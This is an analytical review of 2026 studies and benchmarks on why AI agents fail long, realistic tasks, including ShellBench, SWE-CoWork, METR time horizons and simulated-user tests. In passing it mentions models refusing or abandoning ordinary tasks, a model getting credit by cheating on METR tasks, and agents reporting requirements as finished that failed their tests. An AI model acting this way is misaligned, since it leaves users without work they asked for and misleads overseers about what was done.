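A single score for a long repetitive job can't show whether an agent did the operation wrong or applied it to the wrong item, so *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) scored every item separately. Seven open models worked through documents with up to thousands of items, doing simple operations such as adding numbers, sorting short lists of identifiers or replacing codes with words. Document length includes both the input and the required output.

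| Model | Items correct, 4,000 tokens | Items correct, 128,000 tokens | Documents with no errors, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0% |

The average hides large differences between operations. In the longest documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of the arithmetic items right but only 26.2% of the items that involved rearranging tables.

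Many errors came from models losing their place. In the sorting task, they often sorted correctly but used the wrong line. Without line numbers, average accuracy on the longest documents was 64% lower for sorting and 66% lower for looking up words than with them. Removing the numbers did more harm than shuffling the lines but keeping their numbers.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring. If a model skips line 40 of a numbered list, the checker marks that item wrong and matches the rest by number. In an unnumbered list, the checker treats the answer for line 41 as the answer for line 40, and may mark every later answer wrong. The same error occurs in real work when a program pairs answers with inputs by their order. Numbering the receipts in the expense report would make a skipped receipt visible and keep later amounts from being attached to the wrong receipts.

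Agents that call tools can skip steps too. In seven of Pai and Xian's long runs, the agent jumped from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded.

Willette and colleagues told the models not to think and turned reasoning off where they could, so the scores don't show how the models perform in their normal mode. The researchers also left out proprietary models, which in trial runs often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Longer documents also contained more items, so the study measures the combined effect of length and repetition.

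### Correcting the record

If past errors make new ones more likely, a harness could correct or remove them. Around step 100 of the counting task, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

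*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested a similar remedy in 100-turn conversations where models tracked things such as budgets and stock levels. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, but with the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

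The summary shortened the text, removed the model's old answers and supplied the correct state all at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. A program that always had the right answer generated the summary, whereas a summary in real use can be wrong. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also old.

Shortening the context can thus help a lot or do harm, as it did in Mittal's study. Sinha and colleagues also got better results when they showed the model only its most recent turns, but their task was a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The effect depends on whether the information that later steps need is still there and correct.

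#### A clean record of an uncorrected mistake

Rewriting the history doesn't undo what the agent has done. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents filling in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues. The researchers stopped runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in the plan, and gave GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 one of four versions of the history. They then counted how many of the next few outstanding entries ended up correct.

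| What the history contained | Entries correct |
|---|---:|
| The original mistake | 50.1% |
| A false record of the agent entering the right value | 43.7% |
| The mistake and a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| The mistake and a note explaining it, with the right value | 65.8% |

The false record contained the right value but made the entry look finished, so the agent had less reason to return to it. Most of the truthful note's benefit came from fixing the one entry it named. That makes the note less promising as a general remedy, because a harness would first have to know the right value. About 71% of the runs used all 24 steps allowed, so the differences might have been smaller with a higher limit.

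In a second experiment, the agent received a message that a database change had succeeded or failed, but the message was sometimes false. False success messages left work undone, while false failure messages led to duplicate work. In tasks where the change added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

When the messages were true, the two models together succeeded in 45% of runs after a failure and 49% after a success. One accurate error message therefore seems to lower recent models' success rate only slightly, especially since the agents that saw a failure still had to make the change that had failed. This doesn't show how they would perform after a long series of mistakes.

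### Checks before the next step

Correcting a mistake works best before later steps depend on it. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed failed runs from the first step at which the agent had moved further from completing its task. Replacing the action at that step with the right one led to success in 57–63% of runs, whether the mistake came early or late. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying a correct action at a later step led to success in only 17%.

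A useful check compares the result with something outside the model's own account, such as the date saved on a bill. The style of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In Şenol's conversations, the models' reasoning stayed fairly coherent while their accuracy collapsed.

Asking the model to check itself is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy fell more sharply after that. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check. A separate model can judge the steps, but *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that such judges were worse at locating the first error in the longest runs. Checking each step as it happens is probably better than reviewing the whole run at the end.

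If no outside check is available, the harness can request several answers and take a vote. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* drew at least three answers for every step and discarded malformed ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, it solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. Yet voting barely helped Gemma 3 on the running sum. Voting removes mistakes that vary between answers, but it can't remove one that most of the answers share. *LEAD* (2026) also has the system work a few steps ahead before it settles on an answer, which can expose a bad choice.

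Training can reduce the number of mistakes that need correcting. Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for making valid tool calls as well as for completing the task. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 41.2%, compared with 31.2% when they rewarded only completion, and failed actions took up 2.8% of its record instead of 8.7%. The agent may have improved because its record contained fewer errors, because it wasted fewer actions, or both.

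### Workflows compiled into stages

Many organisations have written procedures for recurring jobs. An agent given such a procedure as one long instruction must keep track of its place, choose the relevant earlier results and follow every condition. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTIC, a system that converts the procedure into a program with explicit stages.

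A separate agent carries out each stage. It sees only the information listed for that stage and must produce a specified result. The program checks the result and chooses the next stage. For example, one medical procedure sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode. An agent with the whole text may require both, or give too much weight to a doctor's note about something else. In the compiled version, the agent for this decision doesn't see the note, and the program applies the "or".

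A language model does the conversion, so ARTIC also checks that the program matches the original procedure. It generates test cases, has a model work through each case with both versions, and revises the program where the outcomes differ.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 488 cases from 11 kinds of work. They compared it with the written procedure and with a program that a coding agent wrote directly.

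| Model doing the work | Written procedure | Coding agent's program | ARTIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 72% | 85% |

The gain over the written procedure averages 28 points, although an ordinary program already provides a good part of it. The difference is larger when a case must be right in every repeated run. On the medical procedure, the compiled version got about 88% of cases right in single runs, compared with about 51% for the written one. About 72% of cases were right in all ten runs with the compiled version, compared with 16% with the written one. This part of the test had only 25 cases, so the ten-run result is roughly 18 cases against four.

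Compilation doesn't always help. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of cases with the written procedure but only 50% with the compiled one. Explicit stages also don't replace the model's judgement. In one procedure, the model still had to decide whether a mismatch in a company's details was a typo or a sign of fraud.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of the compiled workflows helped most. They cut the average input to each agent by 63%, kept out irrelevant results and removed many of the decisions the agent had to make. A company may not need to know which of these mattered most to benefit from the combination. In most of the domains tested, converting a procedure typically took less than five minutes and cost under $3 on average, and the company pays that once for a procedure it may run thousands of times.

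## How often agents fail on realistic work

The experiments described so far mostly test one difficulty at a time, either a vague request, a padded text or a long chain of steps. An ordinary job combines all three. The user writes two sentences, the relevant facts are somewhere in a hundred files, and the last step depends on the first. Several benchmarks from late 2026 also combine them, and the best models still fail a large share of the tasks. Yet the same generation of models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person several days, if the instructions are precise and a program can check the answer.

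### Short requests in cluttered workspaces

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as replying to a clinic or checking freight charges. The median request is 43 words long. A typical workspace holds almost 190 files, including emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. To find out what people ask for, the researchers grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a scenario for each of 233 groups, and developers built the tasks from these scenarios.

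A language model grades 90 of the tasks, each against 5 to 13 yes-or-no criteria, and code checks the other 10. Correctness criteria cover whether the work is right, and safety criteria cover whether the agent avoided harmful or prohibited steps, such as revealing a private message. An agent fails the task if it fails any criterion.

In one task, the agent must pick a dinner spot for Zainab and write a short note about the choice. It has to search 180 files for details missing from the request: three friends are coming, one can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab must be back online by 8:45 pm. One restaurant is listed as open on a saved web page but, according to an email from that afternoon, is closed for a private party. Another has two branches, and the free table is at the more distant one. In the group chat, Zainab also asks that the answer not quote a private note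 from someone called Sana.

Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required sources; without this criterion, 87% would have passed. The request was for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", and agents had to name five to pass: the chat, the calendar, the past receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. An agent that named three of them had arguably answered the question, and a user who only wanted somewhere to eat would have had little reason to complain. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so they may lower the overall scores considerably, though Koc and colleagues don't report by how much.

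Other failures would do the user more harm. In the freight task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment that included the next month's charges. In another task, 76% of attempts didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, though an answer could fail that criterion just by leaving the pickup out, so agents wouldn't necessarily have stranded a child that often. These were the two most frequently failed of 74 safety criteria on a set of public tasks, and agents failed most of the others far less often.

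### The scores, and what changes them

The current version of the study covers 19 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting. It includes 84,600 attempts in total, while the November version had 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The table shows some of the results, and its last column counts only attempts that met every correctness criterion.

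| Model | Passed, all settings | Passed, highest effort | Passed all three attempts | Correct work that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 64.3% | 48.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 63.5% | 47.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 66.4% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 56.3% | 44.8% | 13.8% |
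| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 52.9% | 29.4% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 43.1% | 19.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 27.1% | 7.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 21.0% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

The best single combination was GPT-6.2 Astra in a harness called Pi at the highest effort, which passed 70.0% of attempts. The grading is strict because an attempt must meet all of a task's seven or eight criteria to pass. If the criteria were independent, an agent would have to meet each one about 94% of the time to pass 62.5% of tasks.

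Across all models, 42.9% of attempts passed, 40.0% failed only on correctness, 5.4% failed only on safety and 11.7% failed on both. Most failures therefore involved incomplete or wrong work, but about one in nine correct results had a safety problem, which a user who checks only for correctness would miss. Models with lower pass rates don't always produce less safe work. GPT-6 Luna passes fewer than a fifth of its attempts, but its correct work breaks a safety criterion about half as often as that of Claude Opus 5.5.

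More reasoning helped nearly every model. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4% at its highest. The requests and files were the same at both settings, so the 16-point gain came from better use of information the agent could already reach. Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception and did slightly worse at its highest setting.

Scores depended more on the model than on the harness overall, but not among the five highest-scoring models. Across the 18 models tested in all five harnesses, the gap between the best and worst models in a typical harness was 47.9 points, while the gap between a typical model's best and worst harnesses was 8.3 points. Among the top five, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6. Selecting models for their high scores naturally narrows the gap between them, but the harness can still make a large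 difference to a single model. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code.

The tasks aren't a random sample of everyday requests, so a score of 62.5% doesn't mean that assistants fail 37.5% of what people ask for. Developers filled the workspaces with competing records that could mislead an assistant, and an automated review considered each task's difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Someone whose files are in better order, or who asks for less, should expect fewer failures.

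### When colleagues hold the requirements

The files in the dinner task contain everything the agent needs, but at work much of the necessary information has to come from other people. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that Xinping Lei and colleagues published in November 2026, places a coding agent in a simulated software company (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). It has 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository. For each assignment, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The agent must work out whom to ask, collect the requirements, write the code and check it. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), another workplace benchmark, the colleagues in SWE-CoWork answer questions that supply enough context, so a vague question may not get a useful answer.

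The two best of 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether the requested changes work, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Agents also left some requirements unfinished after learning about them. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

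The researchers then gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The models' test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but they didn't complete more assignments. If test failures were independent and each assignment had between five and six tests, raising the pass rate from 63% to 79% would have raised the completion rate from 8% to about 28%. The failures therefore can't have been independent. Most assignments probably contain at least one requirement that the agents can't meet even when they know about it. Some tests might also check details that the requirements don't specify.

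Faisal reports that Lei and colleagues blame the failures on the whole process of gathering requirements, reconciling them, building the change and verifying it. In the version with complete requirements, however, the agent had nothing left to gather, so its failures there must come mostly from the later stages.

The gap between partial and full success also appears in tasks where agents don't need to ask anyone questions. Stripe, a payments company, tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. Faisal reports that the agents scored 78.1% on average but met all the requirements in only 29.4% of runs. The second figure matters more for a payment system, because a checkout that handles only most payments correctly is of little use to a shop.

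#### Tidy materials and the real folder

Even a realistic benchmark may overstate agents' ability if its designers choose which materials agents receive. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares this to an interview case, for which the interviewer prepares the materials. In a real job, the company's databases and past correspondence exist long before anyone sets the task. The study therefore builds the company first, then compares agents that receive an environment an expert prepared for the task with agents that can see everything the employee could see.

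Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the experts' environments and 68.0% with all the employee's materials, so they failed over a third more criteria with the full materials (32.0% instead of 23.3%). The extra material probably made the relevant facts harder to find, but an expert also does some of the job in advance by choosing what belongs in the folder. In the expense-report example, a tester who supplies only the right receipts has already worked out which period the report covers.

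### Several days of human work, with a checkable answer

METR's results look far better. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time (Ord's T50). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The "week" in its title comes from another news report, and 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

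A horizon of 27 hours describes an agent's success on METR's kind of task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also describes the measure as tied to the suite of tasks used to estimate it. The figure doesn't mean that the agent runs for 27 hours, or that it can do half of all jobs of that length.

The choice of tasks can greatly change a model's time-horizon estimate. When METR enlarged an earlier suite from 170 to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed its testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference.

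Long tasks are especially hard to measure. In that suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the time for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore less certain than the rapid growth in horizons.

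METR also added tasks that no program can grade, and models did worse on them. One task was to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, however, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

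Training is a likely reason for the difference. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is unclear or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. The judgement tasks show a weakness, but there are too few of them to measure how large it is.

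### Shorter horizons inside companies

In November 2026, agents working for OpenAI's researchers finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to company figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length has a time horizon of a few hours, not 27 hours.

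The gap grows when agents must succeed more often. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports these estimates as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google.

| Tasks | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| METR, checkable answers | 50% | up to 27 hours |
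| OpenAI, delegated research | 46% | 2–4 hours |
| OpenAI, estimate by Naam | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Google, estimate by Naam | 80% | 9 minutes |

Naam calculates that METR's method would give horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI's models, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google's, or roughly six hours. Naam extrapolated these two values from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability; METR didn't measure them. They are still plausible. In METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time was about a quarter of the length at which it succeeded 50% of the time. If that ratio still holds, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about seven hours at 80%.

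The post's largest multiples are less convincing. One comparison gives a multiple of 133 over OpenAI's internal figure, based on an extrapolated task length of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, apparently at 80% success. But two months later METR measured about the same length at only 50% success, so the extrapolation and the multiple were probably several times too high.

That still leaves a large gap between METR's tasks and ordinary research work, and differences in the tasks probably explain most of it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR removes uncertainty from them. When it revised its suite in January 2026, it dropped 15 tasks and changed others, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could get credit by cheating. These changes make sense for a test, but at work nobody fixes a confusing request before the agent receives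 it. METR's agents therefore face many dependent steps and often a long record, but seldom incomplete instructions. OpenAI's agents may face all three in the same task.

METR and OpenAI may also measure task time differently. An employee who knows a project can fix in two hours what would take a newcomer a day. If METR times people who are new to a task while OpenAI counts the hours of someone familiar with the project, METR would record a longer time for the same work, and the same agent would appear to have a longer horizon by METR's measure. Naam also discusses the objection that some employee requests may be impossible for anyone. Such requests lower the success rate without showing a weakness in the agent.

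Differences in what counts as success don't seem to help explain the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. The agents' success rate without help was therefore less than half the reported rate. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's charts left out uncertain outcomes. If the November figures follow the same rules, they overstate the agents' success, and the true gap is wider.

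The two rows for OpenAI in the table also suggest that length isn't the main obstacle in real work. Raising the success rate from about 50% to 80% means cutting the task from a few hours to 16 minutes, roughly a tenth of the length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks only needed the length cut to a quarter. Shortening a job helps less when the agent fails for reasons other than length. A ten-minute change to a program can go wrong because nobody told the agent which version the team uses, and making it a five-minute change wouldn't supply that information. The comparison is rough, since the 80% figure is an outsider's estimate and the models differ.

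METR's results are the better guide for a well-specified job with good automatic tests. If someone words a request as they would to a colleague, the results will probably be closer to OpenAI's.

### Can failures be divided among the three situations?

None of the published counts shows what share of failures comes from unclear requests, long contexts or many dependent steps, because they mostly sort failures by what was wrong with the result.

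Agents most often fail by leaving something out. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 51% of failures in the November version of ShellBench, agents had found the right information but left part of the job undone. The December version doesn't repeat this figure. Missing records were also the largest category of failure in the browser-based office work that Shi and colleagues studied, and incomplete work was a major problem in SWE-CoWork. Whatever causes the omissions, it would make sense for a harness to check the finished work against a list of everything the user asked for.

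The cause of an omission is much harder to establish. An agent that leaves the calendar out of its sources for the dinner recommendation may have judged it not "decisive", lost track of it in a long record, or skipped the last step of listing its sources. Koc and colleagues note that their counts can't show which records an agent read or why it left one out.

Other failures fall outside these three categories. In Claude Code, 18.9% of attempts by Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, failed every criterion of the task, compared with at most 0.4% in the other four harnesses. About 13% of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempts in two harnesses failed the same way. These attempts probably produced no file. It is unknown whether the model, the harness or the servers caused the failures, but a long context or a vague request is an unlikely explanation because the same tasks ran normally in other harnesses.

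Trinh and colleagues sorted failed runs by the mistake the agent made, which comes closer to explaining why the runs failed. But every task in their study was deliberately missing information, so the results can't show how often missing information causes failures in a normal mix of work.

Removing one difficulty in an experiment gives a better estimate of how many failures it causes, though only for the tasks tested. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests, and supplying all the requirements reduced that by about 16 percentage points. Missing requirements therefore caused a little over 40% of the failed tests. But supplying them didn't increase the number of completed assignments, so by that measure they caused none of the failures. Which measure is right depends on whether partly finished work is useful to the person who asked for it.

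The difficulties also interact, so a single failure can have more than one cause. Suppose an agent guesses the wrong period for an expense report, then overlooks an email deep in its record that would have corrected the guess. Either a clearer request or better use of the context would have prevented the failure. Assigning it to only one cause would be arbitrary, but if it is counted under both, the shares of failures attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

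### Agents in everyday use

There is little data on failure rates in ordinary use, data that would avoid the artificial traps of a benchmark. OpenAI's internal figures come closest, but they cover skilled researchers at the company that makes the agent, who presumably know better than most people which tasks to give it and when to step in.

More is known about what outside users ask agents to do than about the results they get. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates how long requests to Codex would take a person. By May 2026, 80.6% of the sampled individual users had made at least one request estimated at more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. A language model produced these estimates from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes them as directional rather than exact. The percentages include anyone who made even one such request,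 so long requests may still be a small share of all use. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the requests succeeded.

The figures show that many people ask for work longer than the two-to-four-hour tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time. These requests may still be reasonable, because a failed attempt does little harm if the user notices it quickly, and a partly finished program may still save a day's work.

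Incidents such as the deletion of the PocketOS database show that serious failures happen, but nobody knows how many similar jobs went well. The order system in three clinics has a measured failure rate of about 3% of calls, but that figure covers a single action and has little to do with language models.

Records of real sessions could fill part of the gap. *SWE-chat* (2026) studies how real users interact with coding agents. Such records can show when a user corrects the agent, repeats a request or gives up, but they are less useful for finding errors that the user never notices. If the agent enters a taxi fare of 18.40 as 184.00 and the user thanks it and files the report, the session looks like a success.

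## How far the test results can be trusted

There are few records of how agents fail in ordinary use, so most of the evidence comes from tests. A test score depends on the test designer's choices as well as on the agent.

In the most informative tests, researchers keep a task fixed, change one thing about it, and use a program to check what the agent leaves behind. If the agent then does worse, the change is the likely cause. UnderSpecBench follows this design most strictly. Ji and colleagues wrote one complete request per task by hand and made the other 31 by mechanically swapping phrases. A script rebuilds the same environment before every run.

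| Suite | What varies | What stays fixed | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-BENCH | The kind of gap in the instructions | The intended task and its restrictions | Finishing the work and respecting the restrictions |
| UnderSpecBench | Clarity of the action and target, and the stakes | The environment and the correct action | Changing the right object and nothing else |
| LHAW | Which details are missing, and whether a user can supply them | The original task and its checks | Passing the checks, and the gain per question |
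| HiL-Bench | Whether the agent has the missing facts, can ask for them, or neither | The task and its blockers | Passing the task, and asking relevant questions |
| LOCA-bench | The amount of data around the task | The request | Correct final files or records |
| APIFlow-Bench | The number of subtasks in a chain | The services and the kinds of subtask | The final answer and the steps it depends on |

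Even these designs sometimes change two things at once. AM-BENCH edits both requests and tool descriptions, and a larger LOCA-bench environment gives the agent more work as well as more text.

### Tasks chosen because agents fail them

Trinh and colleagues admitted a task to HiL-Bench only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. At least one model also had to pass it nearly 90% of the time when given all the information. Agents that can't ask therefore score near zero because of how the tasks were selected, and their scores don't show how often real requests lack essential information.

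The mix of tasks in a test can affect the score as much as the agent does. For LHAW, Pu and colleagues made 666 incomplete versions of 222 MCP-Atlas tasks, ran agents on them, and sampled 100 to get the mix they wanted: 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. An agent that succeeded on 10%, 75% and 95% of these three kinds, respectively, would score 46.5% on this mix, but 84.5% if 80 of the 100 requests were benign and the rest were split evenly. Nobody has measured how common each kind is in everyday requests.

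Selecting which requests go into a benchmark doesn't always make it harder. In trial runs on TheAgentCompany, 146 of 215 usable requests (68%) were classed as outcome-critical. The researchers then chose an easier mix for the benchmark, with 40 outcome-critical requests out of 85 (47%).

Selection also explains why three models scored 100% on LHAW's complete MCP-Atlas requests. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that each of those models had solved at least once in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to select the tasks, scored 87% and 93%. Some of the successes behind the 100% scores were probably lucky, and a model might fail the same task in three new runs. Part of the drop from 100% might therefore have appeared even if nobody had deleted anything from the requests. Running the complete requests again after the selection would show how large that part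 is.

The choice of tasks can also change which agent looks best. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that rankings vary with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty, the grader and the software that runs the test.

### Users played by a language model

Testing whether agents ask questions requires someone to answer them, and people are slow and expensive. τ-bench, the customer-service test, uses a language model to play the customer, based on a private description of who the customer is and what they want. The agent has company policies and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result. A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated user act, for example by changing a phone setting.

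The agent's score can change considerably depending on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user in 375 tasks from this family. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks. They ran each task only once with each simulated user, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but with 114 retail tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

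The simulated users were supposed to reveal information only when the agent asked for it, but they broke this rule more often than any other. One customer, for example, began a phone-support conversation by volunteering a name and number. Such early disclosures changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful runs they saved the agent about one tool call. The simulated user broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of successful runs. This is a serious problem for a test of whether agents ask for missing information, because the user may volunteer the fact the agent was supposed to ask for, and the score doesn't show when this happens.

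The true share may be higher, since a language model also judged the simulated users. In 54 phone-support runs, a program separately found that the simulated user had skipped an action it should have taken. The language model had passed 23 of those runs on every criterion.

People are harder to serve than most simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer than with people. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote and 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote. A simulated customer might give a name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person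 would just ask for help with a return.

However, a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role's instructions. The human participants were also playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them.

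*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that human users caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations with agents, through ambiguity, misunderstandings or only partly following instructions. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate the share of failures caused by agents' execution and hide how badly agents handle confusing customers. Using a single simulated user also hides differences between people. The rate at which agents took the right action with wrong details ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% across groups of human users, and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With simulated users, it was 32.2%.

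*AppWorld-UL* (2026), by contrast, reports a review of 312 replies from its simulated user, of which only four (1.3%) were judged wrong. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's scores by only a few points. These findings conflict with Jain and Sandhu's less than they seem to, because *AppWorld-UL* counted single replies while Jain and Sandhu counted whole conversations. At 1.3% per reply, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain a wrong one. Answering a question correctly may also be easier for a language model than holding information back.

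HiL-Bench gives prepared answers instead of allowing free conversation, but Meta's Llama 3.3, which matches questions to blockers, can still make mistakes. When Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of all relevant questions. If the errors were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only about 69% of the time, though it could rephrase a question and try again. A question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one of them, whereas a colleague would normally answer both.

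Test designers can at least use evidence to choose the model that simulates the user. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the customer-service test, compared three candidates with both strong and weak agents, measuring how often each candidate made mistakes and how often those mistakes changed the result. GLM-5.2 made the fewest mistakes with every agent. It made no fewer when the agent was also GLM-5.2, so it didn't seem to favour agents running on the same model.

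### One success or three in a row

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested in-car assistants on 240 tasks with a simulated driver, 58 tools and 19 written policies. A hundred are ordinary requests. Another 90 need a tool, a setting or a piece of data that the researchers removed, so the assistant must admit it can't do what the driver wants. The remaining 50 are ambiguous. If the driver asks to go to Paris and there are several routes, the assistant should first look for a stored preference and ask only if it finds none.

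The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs, and the share it solved in all three. All five models used reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary, once / all three | Something removed, once / all three | Ambiguous, once / all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% / 80% | 71% / 48% | 68% / 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% / 66% | 82% / 60% | 68% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% / 61% | 81% / 57% | 70% / 42% |
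| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% / 67% | 74% / 52% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% / 59% | 75% / 41% | 52% / 22% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 solved the same number of ambiguous tasks at least once, but Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at five more of the 50 tasks. That difference is small enough that it could be chance. The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time is more reliable, because it appears for every model and every type of task. All of these models now have stronger successors.

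GPT-5 was often able to take the right steps but didn't always take them. One policy requires a weather check before opening the sunroof, and GPT-5 did this in only some runs. In about 90% of its failures on ambiguous requests, it acted or asked before gathering the information it needed.

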